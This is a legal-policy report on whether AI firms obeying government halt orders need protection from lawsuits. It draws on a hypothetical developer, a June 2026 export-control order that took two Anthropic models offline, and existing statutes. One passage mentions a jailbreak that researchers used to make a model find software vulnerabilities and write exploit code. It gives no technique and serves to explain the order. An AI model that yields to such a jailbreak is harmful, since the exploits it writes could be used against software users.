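# Liability protection for AI developers and cloud providers that comply with a government halt order

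## What a halt order is and who could sue a firm that obeys it

A halt order is a binding government order to suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of an AI model. As of December 2026, no US federal statute provides for such orders by name, though members of Congress have proposed several that would. According to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026), the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce stop a developer from building, deploying or internally using a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models) that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and lapse after 90 days, but it could be renewed. Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give the government emergency authority to order a shutdown after a serious incident, according to Rep.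 Lieu's office. A government order took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026, and Lieu has complained that the government had to improvise with "a blunt trade instrument".

A firm that obeys such an order breaks promises to other people, and some of them may sue. The question is whether Congress should pass a compliance shield, a legal rule that protects a firm from private claims over what it did to obey. The usual model is the PREP Act, the 2005 statute that shields makers and distributors of vaccines and other medical countermeasures from most suits during a declared emergency. Whether AI firms need a similar shield depends on who could sue them and what those plaintiffs could win under current law.

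Larkfield, a hypothetical developer, earns most of its revenue from one model. One enterprise customer, a freight broker, pays $6 million a year to run its dispatch desk on the model. Larkfield rents computing power under a five-year contract and owes $2 billion a year whether or not it uses the machines. A cloud provider (a company that rents out computers or resells access to another firm's model) resells Larkfield's model under an exclusive deal. Outside shareholders own a third of Larkfield. The Commerce Department orders Larkfield to stop serving the model for 45 days, and Larkfield stops within the hour.

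### The possible claimants

The freight broker's claim is for breach of contract, because Larkfield promised a service and did not deliver it for 45 days. The broker wants back the fees for those days, about $740,000, and the profit it lost when its dispatchers went back to the telephone, which it puts at $10 million. Only the lost profit is worth much of a lawsuit, and the more a customer has built its work around a model, the more its lost profit exceeds its fees.

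The order has not hurt the company that rents Larkfield its computers, because its machines are still running and available. It has a claim only if Larkfield stops paying. At $2 billion a year, 45 days of payments come to about $247 million. Real commitments can be larger. CoreWeave (2025), which rents out computing power for AI, put the total value of its contracts with OpenAI at up to about $22.4 billion. If OpenAI paid that evenly over five years, 45 days of payments would come to about $550 million.

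The cloud reseller's customers lose access to the model and may sue the reseller. The reseller will seek to recover from Larkfield whatever it pays them, plus its own lost margin. If the reseller promised not to carry rival models but buys one anyway to keep its customers running, Larkfield could sue it for breaking that promise. The reseller would argue that the halt released it from the promise.

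Shareholders could sue Larkfield for misleading them, but not merely because their shares fell when the order became public. Under section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act, they would have to show that the firm knowingly or recklessly misled them about something material, for example by calling a shutdown a remote risk when it already had a warning letter from the Commerce Department. They could also sue the directors, usually on the company's behalf, for ignoring signs of danger in bad faith. Obeying a valid order is about the safest thing a board can do, because corporate law does not let directors break the law for profit. Both claims instead concern what the firm said or failed to supervise before the order, so a shield limited to acts of obedience would not block them.

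The last group of possible plaintiffs is people who never dealt with Larkfield. Suppose a pharmacy chain uses the model to catch dangerous drug combinations, and a patient is poisoned after Larkfield shuts the model down. The patient has no contract with Larkfield and would have to sue for negligence. Courts generally don't let strangers recover purely financial losses this way, so the claims that matter are for physical injury. Even then, it would be hard to argue that Larkfield had a duty to keep running a service the government had forbidden. The patient would do better to argue that Larkfield stopped the service carelessly, because it gave the pharmacy no warning and no older model to fall back on.

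Contracts give the developer less protection against such a patient, who never agreed to them, but they can shift the cost to the customer. OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 disclaims any rights for third parties and requires the customer to cover third-party claims related to the customer's own applications. Under similar terms, the pharmacy could end up paying for the patient's suit against Larkfield as well as the suit against itself.

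### Claims for harm before the halt

All of these claims arise from the halt. Claims about what the model did before it are separate. Suppose the Commerce Department issued the order because the model had helped an intruder drain accounts at a bank. The bank would have the same claim if Larkfield had ignored the order and kept the model running. That suggests a workable test, which is that a compliance shield has no reason to cover a claim that obeying the order doesn't affect. The wording of the shield matters because one for losses "caused by compliance with the order" would not affect the bank's suit, while one for claims "relating to the model" might extinguish it.

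The test does not settle every claim. The freight broker may argue that Larkfield tested its model carelessly, that this carelessness provoked the order, and that Larkfield therefore caused the $10 million loss. The halt caused the loss, but the alleged fault came before it. If the shield bars this claim, it protects a reckless developer as fully as an unlucky one, but if it allows the claim, every competent plaintiff's lawyer will plead carelessness and the shield will stop few suits. Any statute has to choose between these results, and much of the disagreement about shields is about that choice.

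### What the law provides without a statute

Larkfield's first line of protection is its own contracts. A force majeure clause excuses a party from performing when an outside event prevents it. ConductAtlas' *Force majeure exclusion for payment obligations* (2026), a record from a site that monitors companies' terms, counts clauses of this type on 281 of 343 platforms. Many explicitly name government action. In its customer agreement of June 2026, AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, lists "acts or orders of government" among the causes that excuse it, and OpenAI lists "governmental action".

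AI firms also reserve a right to suspend service, which is often the stronger protection because the contract itself then permits the stop. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as they stood in November 2026, the company may suspend access if it "reasonably believes or determines" that providing the service is "prohibited by applicable law". It then has "no liability for any damage, liabilities, losses" that follow. The words "reasonably believes" would probably cover a firm that, in an emergency, read an ambiguous order broadly and cut off some customers whom the order did not reach, so long as the reading was sensible.

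The contracts also limit damages. Anthropic excludes lost profits and caps other damages at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. AWS has a similar cap and disclaims all liability for unavailability of its services, apart from service credits. OpenAI also uses a 12-month cap, but lifts it for gross negligence or willful misconduct. If the freight broker had signed terms like Anthropic's, its $10 million claim for lost profit would fail even if Larkfield had no excuse for stopping, and it could recover at most $6 million for anything else. It would also have to bring the claim alone, in arbitration, because Anthropic's customers waive jury trials and class actions.

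These protections are so broad that customers may do worse than they expect. OpenAI's force majeure clause does not excuse customers from paying. Unless the law or the agreement provides otherwise, fees are non-refundable and a customer cannot cancel a minimum commitment. Read literally, these terms could require a customer to pay its minimum for weeks in which the government had shut the service off. Under general contract law, however, a party that receives nothing can usually withhold payment, even when the other side's failure to perform is excused. An arbitrator would have to decide whether the terms or the general rule prevails. OpenAI's January 2026 business terms keep the payment exception, according to ConductAtlas.

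If a contract doesn't cover government orders, courts apply a default excuse. The rule is in section 264 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American case law. As quoted in *Governmental regulations or orders* (2020), a guide by the law firm Reed Smith, it says that if complying with a domestic or foreign order makes performance impracticable, the absence of that order counts as a basic assumption of the contract. The party that cannot perform is then excused, unless its own fault led to the order. The rule is old. Page's *The Law Of Contracts* gives the example of a six-year contract to build reservoirs. Britain's Ministry of Munitions stopped the work in wartime and sold off the plant, and the court treated the contract as over.

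A 45-day halt is a much smaller interruption, and the law treats it differently. Seyfarth's *Reemergence of the Doctrine of Temporary Impracticality or Frustration Under Section 269* (2020) discusses the rule that a temporary obstacle suspends the duty to perform while it lasts but does not end the contract, unless performing afterwards would be materially more burdensome. Larkfield would have to restore the freight broker's service when the order lapsed, and the broker would still be its customer.

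Section 2-615 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state except Louisiana has enacted in some form, covers sales of goods. The Maine Legislature's *Excuse by failure of presupposed conditions*, a typical version, excuses a seller who complies in good faith with a government order "whether or not it later proves to be invalid". This is very nearly a compliance shield, because the seller need not litigate the order before obeying it. If the order removes only part of the seller's capacity, the seller must share what is left fairly among its customers. Access to a model over the internet looks more like a service than a good, so Larkfield could ask a court to apply section 2-615 by analogy but could not count on the court agreeing.

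Both excuses are also weaker when the halt order was foreseeable. Reed Smith describes section 264 as a rule for parties who had little or no reason to expect the change in the law, and by late 2026 an AI developer has plenty of reason to expect a halt order. In an interview for TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, the Reed Smith partner Monique Bhargava said that companies already ask AI vendors for the contractual ability to stop a system that goes wrong. A developer that signs such a contract after discussing shutdowns at length, and still promises uninterrupted service with no exception for government orders, may have accepted the risk of a halt order. Section 2-615 excuses a seller only so far as the seller has not "assumed a greater obligation".

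The reseller faces a further difficulty because the order is addressed to Larkfield and blocks the reseller only indirectly. The law review note *Indirect Governmental Prevention of Performance* is about a similar case, *City of Valdez v. Valdez Development Co.* A developer missed its construction deadlines on a city site and blamed a federal injunction, which barred the Secretary of the Interior from permitting the trans-Alaska pipeline but did not bind the developer. A cloud provider with terms like those of AWS need not rely on such arguments against its own customers, because it can end a service at once if a partner who supplies the underlying technology stops doing so, or to comply with "requests of governmental entities".

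The default rules help Larkfield least with its compute bill. The best public guide to such contracts is CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, signed in May 2025 under New York law. Its force majeure clause covers "government actions or restrictions" but leaves payment obligations in place. The customer stops paying only for computing that the supplier fails to deliver. A halt order addressed to the developer leaves the supplier's machines running, so on these terms Larkfield would still owe all $247 million, though it could offset this with whatever value it got from running other models on the machines. New York's version of section 2-615, the New York State Senate's *Excuse by Failure of Presupposed Conditions*, refers to sellers, and here Larkfield is the buyer.

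If the government addressed the order to the supplier instead, the result would be reversed. CoreWeave may suspend OpenAI's service for as long as a binding demand from a regulator with authority over it requires, and OpenAI's fees stop unless its own breach was the sole cause of the suspension. If a force majeure event lasts 30 days, as it would under a 45-day halt order, OpenAI may terminate the affected order and recover prepaid fees. Which company a halt order names could therefore shift hundreds of millions of dollars from one company to another, and officials drafting an order in a hurry may not realize this. The force majeure clause also applies only to events "not due to its own negligence", so the argument about careless testing could matter here too. Terms also vary between customers. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta allows suspension under a governmental order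 "without incurring obligation or liability", and that clause does not promise to cancel fees.

An American immunity statute might not protect a firm under every contract. Anthropic's business customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK contract with an Irish company under Irish law, and disputes go to an arbitrator in Dublin. An American halt order might well excuse performance as a matter of contract, but a firm could not assume that the arbitrator would apply the immunity statute.

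### Four remedies, and who bears the loss

Suppose the freight broker negotiated its own contract instead of signing standard terms. The contract guarantees service, lets the broker recover lost profits and makes no exception for government orders. The broker's $10 million claim is then strong, and Congress is deciding what to do about claims like it.

Immunity from suit would end the case before the parties exchange evidence. Larkfield would pay a lawyer to file one motion, and the broker would bear the whole $10 million loss. With a defense to liability, Larkfield would have to plead and prove that the order was binding, that it covered the broker's service, and that Larkfield did what the order required and no more. If Larkfield proved this, the broker would again bear the loss, but legal fees would be higher, perhaps $1 million if the defense went to a hearing. The two protections also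 differ in how they treat overcompliance. If the order covered only foreign users and Larkfield cut off everyone, a well-drafted defense would fail and Larkfield would pay, while a broad immunity might still protect it.

An indemnity is a promise to repay another party for its losses, and here the government would make that promise. If the broker sues and wins $10 million, Larkfield pays it and the Treasury reimburses Larkfield, so taxpayers bear the loss. With a compensation fund, the broker files a claim with an agency instead of suing and collects whatever the rules allow. If they allow half of proven losses and the fund replaces the right to sue, the broker bears $5 million and whoever finances the fund, either taxpayers or AI developers through a levy, bears the rest. Congress can combine remedies, and the obvious combination is immunity with a fund, since the fund gives some compensation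 to people who can no longer sue.

None of this necessarily relieves Larkfield of its compute bill. The order only required it to stop serving a model, so it would be hard to argue that Larkfield refused to pay its suppliers in order to comply. A shield could protect the firm from its customers' claims and still leave it $247 million short.

### The main case on each side

The case for a shield rests on speed. If a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, the government wants it shut down within the hour, and does not want the developer's general counsel to spend that hour checking negotiated contracts with a few hundred large customers for any that lack a government-order exception. Doubt about the order's validity makes the delay worse. Only the sales statute expressly protects a firm that obeys in good faith an order that a court later strikes down, and that statute may not apply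 to AI services. Suing the firm afterwards would also achieve little if the order was valid, because the firm had no lawful choice and could not act differently next time in response to a judgment. Lieu was arguing for his own bill when he said that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure," but the point applies equally to deciding who pays.

However, immunity and a successful defense both leave the loss with the customer, who had no say in how the developer built or tested the model and who may have paid extra for a guarantee that the statute would now cancel. Standard terms already protect developers from most customer claims, so a shield would mainly affect contracts in which a developer knowingly sold that guarantee. A developer that expects to pay its customers when a regulator shuts it down also has a reason, beyond its own lost revenue, to avoid giving the regulator cause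 and to keep an older model ready as a fallback. A shield could weaken that incentive by removing the payment, a problem economists call moral hazard.

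## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

In June 2026 Anthropic received an order much like the one in the invented Larkfield example. On June 12 the US Commerce Department told the company that it needed a license before giving any foreign person access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic turned both off for every customer that evening, and the restriction lasted 18 days. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called it the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Congress had passed no compliance shield for AI firms, so the episode gives some idea of how a developer, a cloud provider and their customers behave without one.

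### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, three days before the order. Both were built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of vetted partners could use it, mainly for defensive cybersecurity. AWS began offering Fable 5 to its customers on the day of the release, from data centers in Virginia and Stockholm.

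Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. Anthropic said the letter barred access by any foreign national inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees, and gave no specifics about the security concern. Tech Jack Solutions' *Fable 5 Refund Window Closes June 20* (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that officials contacted the company at about 1:15 p.m. and gave it roughly 90 minutes. Both accounts could be true if a phone call came before the letter. The gap would matter in a lawsuit, because a firm that shuts down in response to a call does not yet have an order to show a court.

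Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers. They had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model past its safeguards, and used it to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic ran the exploit task on eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight could do it. The company complied with the order but said publicly that such a narrow finding did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

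Anthropic met Commerce officials the following Monday, while more than 100 cybersecurity experts called for a reversal (Stan, *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban*, 2026). Commerce first eased the order on June 26, when Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a second letter that let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic described the partners as US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5, the model that most customers had been using, remained offline.

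Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. Lutnick rescinded the controls on June 30, after Anthropic added these safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. He wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests, Fortune (2026) reported. Access returned on July 1, and the cloud platforms were to follow "as quickly as possible". Engineers at Classmethod ran the model on Amazon's service the same day, according to *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

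### A license requirement sent by private letter

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which notifies one company that a particular activity now requires a license. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to American exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment. The government does not publish those letters, which concern specific buyers, usually in China, so a chip firm that receives one knows exactly which sales it loses. Anthropic's letter, by contrast, applied to every foreign person in the world.

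The letter required a license but did not order Anthropic to shut anything down. Anthropic had no license, so on a Friday evening the requirement had the effect of a ban. A compliance shield would have to account for this. If the statute protected firms that obey an order to "suspend" or "cease" deployment, a customer's lawyer could argue that a license requirement is not such an order.

The government did not announce the legal basis. Just Security thought it was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Mayer Brown, writing on June 30, identified two grounds in the letter. One is a section of that act that allows Commerce to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a license when an item might be diverted to military intelligence services in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

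Both grounds are open to challenge. A customer who uses Fable 5 sends text to Anthropic's computers and gets text back, but never receives the model. Commerce concluded in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill pending in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests its sponsors think it has none now. The military-intelligence rule is tied to particular countries, yet the letter also covered a user in Toronto. Mayer Brown accepted that the public record gave some factual support for the government's worry about foreign intelligence services, but found no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds.

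These doubts matter for liability because a customer could argue that an invalid letter never legally prevented Anthropic from providing the service. Anthropic would reply that it could hardly ignore a letter signed by a cabinet secretary when willful violations of export controls can bring criminal penalties. Unless export-control law protected the company, the outcome would depend on its contracts and on how sympathetic a court or arbitrator was. A shield limited to valid orders would not have helped much, because Anthropic would still have had to guess within a few hours how a judge would interpret three old advisory opinions.

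### Why Anthropic cut off everyone

The directive "did not order a general public shutdown", according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*. Americans in the United States could lawfully have kept using Fable 5. Anthropic said it took the models offline for everyone because the order took effect immediately and it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S* described the company as having acted "voluntarily in a manner of speaking".

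The explanation is believable, and checking passports at login would not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig pointed out that businesses build these models into internal tools, automated agents and their own products. Anthropic can see that a request comes from a software company in San Jose, but not whether the engineer who typed it is Canadian. Blocking foreign accounts would therefore have left many foreign users connected through American accounts.

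Anthropic therefore did more than the order required, though it is hard to fault the company for that on the first night. It is uncertain whether a defense to liability would protect it. A court that read the order literally would reject the defense, because the order did not require Anthropic to cut off a user in Ohio. A more generous court would consider what Anthropic could actually have done that evening and accept the defense. A statute could adopt the generous reading by protecting any step reasonably necessary to comply. Anthropic's own terms take this approach with the words "reasonably believes".

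What is reasonably necessary changes with time, however. By the second week, Anthropic might have been able to restore Fable 5 to a defense contractor that already checks its employees' citizenship and would vouch for every user. Anthropic did not address this option in either of its posts. The release to trusted partners does not prove that such a restoration was feasible, because the second letter also exempted the partners' foreign employees, so nobody had to sort users by nationality. Still, 18 days is a long time to rely on an explanation about real-time checks, and that explanation would become less convincing in a halt of several months. Congress could give a firm wide latitude for the first few days and then require it to show that it was working to narrow the shutdown.

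Anthropic also had an incentive to cut off more users than the order required. Leaving even one foreign user connected risked export penalties, while cutting off an American by mistake risked only a contract claim, which its standard terms had already made small. Lost revenue and angry customers gave it reasons to limit the shutdown, and it plainly wanted the models back. But a liability shield that removed the remaining contract risk would further weaken the incentive to avoid cutting off people the order did not cover.

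### Whether Anthropic brought the order on itself

A customer might accept that Anthropic had to obey the order but argue that careless safeguards had provoked it. The June facts show how hard that claim could be to decide. The customer would point out that Anthropic fixed the problem in under three weeks and ask why it had not done so before launch. Anthropic would answer that it had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others, and had warned at launch that no model can resist every jailbreak. It could add that weaker, publicly available models could do the same things, so the reported jailbreak gave an attacker almost nothing new.

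The public record favors Anthropic in this argument, but most of that record comes from Anthropic, including the report that the Commerce Department's own testers found the safeguards "extraordinarily strong". The government presented its evidence to the company verbally and did not publish it. An arbitrator deciding whether Anthropic had been careless would want to know what officials had seen and why it alarmed them, and might have no way to find out.

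The new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, so some customers got back a slightly worse product than the one they had lost. The order did not specify the classifier, but Anthropic built it to get the order lifted. A liability shield limited to the period of the halt would not cover claims over this change.

### Amazon acted without an order of its own

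AWS also withdrew both models. It told customers in a service notice, reproduced in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), that Anthropic "has asked us to revoke access" for "all users in all regions" to support compliance with the directive. Reuters' *Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5* carried the same wording on June 12. Nothing in the notice suggests that Commerce had written to Amazon, and no report of a separate letter has appeared. Google and Microsoft also sold Fable 5 through their clouds, and Anthropic's restoration post lists both among the platforms where it had to re-enable access.

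AWS also cut off its customers' access, but on weaker legal ground than Anthropic. A shield for "the recipient of an order" would cover Anthropic but not AWS. AWS would have to rely on its customer agreement, which is probably good enough, and it might have run a risk if it had kept serving foreign users after learning of the directive. A smaller reseller that had negotiated terms with each customer could be badly exposed. The simplest remedy would be to extend any shield to companies that act at the request of the firm named in the order, provided that the request matches what the order covers. Here, Anthropic asked for more than the letter required, and AWS had no obvious way of knowing that except by reading Anthropic's public statement.

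AWS customers would find little evidence that AWS broke a promise to them. In *Claude Fable 5*, a technical page for developers, AWS stated that it would retire the model "no sooner than" June 9, 2027. This reads more naturally as a promise about retirement than as a guarantee of a year's supply, though a customer could argue the latter, and AWS did not retire the model. Mythos 5 customers had even less basis for a claim, because AWS's *Claude Mythos 5* describes that model as a preview offered as a "Beta Service".

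Amazon's researchers wrote the report that led to the order, and its cloud business then had to withdraw the product. If an AWS customer blamed Amazon for causing the shutdown, a liability shield for complying with the order would not help, because the research came before the order. Governments want companies to look for dangerous flaws in AI models and disclose them, so there is a case for protecting that work through a separate provision.

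### An order that customers could not read

Customers learned from Anthropic what the order covered. The government had not published the letter, its reasons or its legal basis when Just Security wrote about it, and is-informed letters normally stay private. The law firm Mayer Brown described some details of the letter on June 30, when the halt was already ending.

The two descriptions do not quite match. Anthropic wrote of "foreign nationals". In Mayer Brown's account, the letter required a license for any export of the models, including to any "foreign person", a term that in export regulations generally excludes lawful permanent residents. A French engineer in Boston with a green card was therefore covered by the ban as Anthropic described it, but probably not as Commerce wrote it. The reverse may have been true of an American citizen working in London, since sending something abroad can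 be an export regardless of who receives it. The difference did not affect either person's access, because Anthropic had turned the models off for everyone, but it would matter greatly to a claim that the shutdown went too far.

Businesses also had to work out their own duties without the text of the directive. Greenberg Traurig advised clients to find every tool that might use the two models, check which foreign employees and contractors could reach them, and be ready to block or reroute that access "until the scope of the directive becomes clearer". It also warned that switching to another model might require a company to review its promises to its own customers again. All of this work cost money, and little of that cost would count as damages under Anthropic's terms.

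Secrecy also affects the choice between immunity and a defense. To prove a defense, a firm must at some point produce the letter, and the customer can then check whether the shutdown went further than the letter required. If the firm were immune from suit and the order stayed unpublished, customers would have to rely entirely on the word of the company that cut them off. Congress could avoid this by granting immunity only if the order's scope is published. The intelligence behind the order could remain secret.

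### Refunds

Anthropic apologized for the disruption on June 12 and thanked users for their patience on June 30, but did not mention refunds either time. Tech Jack Solutions, citing Forbes, reported that subscribers who had upgraded to a Pro, Max or Team plan between June 9 and June 14 could get a prorated refund if they canceled by June 20. The site added that it had found no working Anthropic page to confirm this. If the report is right, the refund was limited to people who had probably bought a plan to get Fable 5, and someone who had subscribed in May and then moved a project onto the new model would have received nothing.

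Subscribers got some extra use of Fable 5 after it came back. The shutdown had ended their introductory period of included access after three days, according to the Indian newspaper Free Press Journal. From July 1 they could spend up to half of their weekly usage limit on the model. Anthropic first set this offer to end on July 7, then extended it twice, to July 19. It happened to last about as long as the outage, but the company did not present it as compensation. Anthropic also gave a one-time credit to Pro subscribers and standard Team seats, but its *Claude Fable 5 one-time free credits promotion* ties the credit to the model's move to pay-as-you-go pricing in July.

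### The one lawsuit

News and legal reporting up to early December 2026 mentions only one lawsuit over the shutdown. It is against the government, and Anthropic is not a party. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, filed the suit in federal court in Washington on June 23. Its developers include Canadians working from Canada. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked the court to set the directive aside.

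Legion told the court that it had a "contractual right and license to access and use Fable 5", as quoted in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). A customer could assert the same right in a contract claim against Anthropic. Legion used it to show that the government had injured it. That made sense, since Legion wanted the model back and only the government could allow its Canadian staff to use it. The complaint alleges that Commerce exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act and two other statutes. A week later Lutnick rescinded the order, so there was little left for an injunction to stop. No ruling has been reported. SamSearch, a website for government contractors, described the case as continuing in mid-August, but it gives the wrong filing date.

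In the same month, Karl Kahn filed an unrelated class action against Anthropic in California, claiming that the $100 and $200 Max plans deliver far less usage than advertised, according to Creative Collaboration's *Anthropic lawsuit claims it oversold $200 Claude plans* (2026). Subscribers were evidently willing to sue over modest sums, but none is known to have sued over the shutdown. Eighteen days of a $200 monthly plan cost about $120, and the plan still included Anthropic's other models throughout.

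No cloud partner or investor is known to have sued Anthropic either. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because arbitration is usually private and some business customers may have brought claims that were never reported. Others may have settled for credits. There is also still time to sue, since California generally allows four years to sue over a written contract.

The losses were also unusually small. Few customers can have rebuilt their businesses around a model in three days, and they could go back to Claude Opus 4.8, which they had been using the week before. No customer in the June case is known to have been in the position of Larkfield's freight broker.

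The order is also limited evidence on whether a government needs to offer liability protection to get fast compliance. Anthropic thought the order was mistaken and had no special protection from customer lawsuits, yet it turned the models off within hours. That counts against the idea that fear of lawsuits would make a developer hesitate. But Anthropic had broad standard terms, faced export penalties if it delayed, and kept selling its other models. A developer told to stop serving its only product for six months, with several hundred negotiated contracts to honor, would have far more reason to consult its lawyers before complying.

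## Existing statutes that protect firms for obeying government orders

Anthropic obeyed the June order without a statute to protect it from claims by its customers. Since the First World War, Congress has passed a series of laws that protect firms in other industries from having to pay damages for doing what the government required. An AI bill could copy any of these laws, but the protection they give varies considerably, sometimes because of a single word.

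### Export-control law has no shield

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law behind the June order, punishes a firm that exports without a required license, but nothing in it bars a customer's claim against a firm that obeys. Anthropic would have had to rely on its own terms and on the general excuses in contract law.

This is partly an accident. The previous export statute lapsed in August 2001, and for the next 17 years presidents kept the export regulations in force under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which has a protective clause. A chipmaker that lost a sale because of a private Commerce Department letter in 2010 could have used that clause as a defense. When Congress gave export controls their own statute again in 2018, it did not carry the clause over. Anthropic's lawyers might still have tried to use it, because Commerce's regulations still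 cite IEEPA as one of their legal bases, including in the part that contains the rule on military intelligence services cited in the letter. But that argument is a weak one to rely on when a company has only a few hours to decide.

### Six clauses compared

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put defense orders ahead of civilian ones and allocate scarce materials, and section 707 protects firms that obey these orders. Section 708(o) gives a separate defense to firms that break contracts while carrying out a voluntary agreement the government has approved. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared an emergency block dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest. Under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the Energy Department can order a power plant to run during a shortage. Two sections of surveillance law,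 1881a and 1885a, protect communications firms that help intelligence agencies. Section 512(g) of the copyright statute protects online hosts that take down material after a complaint. The complaint comes from a private copyright owner, but the host, like a firm under a halt order, must act quickly on a demand that may turn out to be wrong.

| Clause | Who is protected | Against which claims | Good faith required? | If the order proves invalid | Who pays |
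|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, section 707 | Any person | Damages and penalties resulting from compliance | No | Protection continues | The customer |
| Defense Production Act, section 708(o) | Firms carrying out an approved agreement | Breach of contract | No, but the firm must limit the other side's losses | Not addressed | The customer, for losses the firm could not prevent |
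| IEEPA, section 1702(a)(3) | Any person | Contract obligations and all other liability | Yes, for the general bar on liability | Not addressed expressly | The customer or creditor |
| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | Parties complying with the order | Environmental violations only | No, but the act must be necessary to comply | Protection continues for acts while the order was in effect | Whoever the parties agree on, or the regulator decides |
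| Surveillance law, sections 1881a and 1885a | Anyone who assisted an intelligence agency | All civil suits over the assistance | No | No ruling on the program's legality is needed | The government pays for help given under a directive; customers bear their own losses |
| Copyright law, section 512(g) | Online hosts | Any claim over the takedown | Yes | Protection continues if the material proves lawful | The user, or a complainant who knowingly lied |

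### Pressure that falls short of an order

As codified, section 707 of the Defense Production Act covers acts "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance with a rule, regulation, or order" issued under the Act. A telephone call is not obviously any of these, so a firm that shuts down after a call from officials, as Anthropic might have done in June, could have trouble claiming protection under similar wording.

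The leading case is *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas*, decided by the Fifth Circuit in 1976. In the mid-1960s Eastern ordered nearly a hundred jets from Douglas Aircraft, which later became part of McDonnell Douglas. About 90 arrived late, by an average of roughly 80 days. The manufacturer blamed the Vietnam War, because military work had taken up the capacity of its suppliers of engines and other parts. Some of that work carried formal priority ratings under the Defense Production Act, but for much of it officials preferred to ask suppliers to put the military first and keep their legal powers in reserve, a practice known as jawboning. A jury found for Eastern, and the trial court awarded it about $24.5 million.

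The Fifth Circuit reversed and ordered a new trial. It held that a supplier that complied with informal government requests could claim the same excuse as one that had waited for a written order, provided the government had the power to compel it. The court also corrected the trial judge on foreseeability. The sales contracts excused delays caused by government priorities, and the court held that when a contract names an event as an excuse, it does not matter whether the parties could foresee it. That holding is useful to AI developers, for whom a halt order is now foreseeable. The court left it to the next jury to decide whether Eastern had told the manufacturer promptly enough that it regarded the late deliveries as a breach.

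A developer that shut down after a threatening call from the Commerce Department would cite this case first, but it would help less than it appears to. The court was interpreting a contract with a generous list of excuses as well as the statute, so the decision does not establish that section 707 alone covers a telephone call. The officials who pressured Douglas's suppliers also clearly had the power to issue formal orders, whereas it was doubtful that Commerce had the power it used in June. IEEPA's wording is safer for such a firm because it covers any "regulation, instruction, or direction". A license requirement sent by letter fits those words better than it fits "order" in section 707.

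### Orders that courts later strike down

Section 707 has a simpler rule for invalid orders than the other clauses do. It protects the firm even if a court "thereafter" declares the order invalid, and it has no good-faith test. A company could denounce an order as illegal, obey it and keep its protection. The word "thereafter" sets the one limit, which is that a firm cannot expect protection if it keeps obeying an order after a court has struck it down.

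IEEPA's liability clause, in the U.S. Code section titled *Presidential authorities*, has two sentences. The first makes compliance a "full acquittance and discharge for all purposes" of the complying person's obligation. The phrase comes from the Trading with the Enemy Act, under which a bank that had handed an enemy's deposit to the government could treat its debt to the depositor as settled. The second sentence bars liability for anything a person does or omits in good faith in reliance on IEEPA or a direction issued under it. Neither sentence mentions invalid orders, but a court would probably read the second to cover them, because a firm that obeys a valid order hardly needs a good-faith rule.

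Good faith is difficult to prove. Anthropic said publicly that the June directive was a mistake. A firm that thinks an order is a mistake doesn't necessarily think it unlawful, and could obey it in good faith even if it did, but a customer's lawyer would want to read the firm's internal emails on the subject. The resulting document requests and depositions are much of the legal cost that liability protection should spare the firm.

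The validity of an order under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) can be in serious doubt. In 2020 the first Trump administration used IEEPA to forbid American companies from carrying TikTok in their app stores or hosting it. Two federal judges blocked the restrictions before they took effect, largely because IEEPA does not let the president regulate the import or export of "information or informational materials". A language model's output is mostly text, so a customer could make the same argument against a halt order based on IEEPA.

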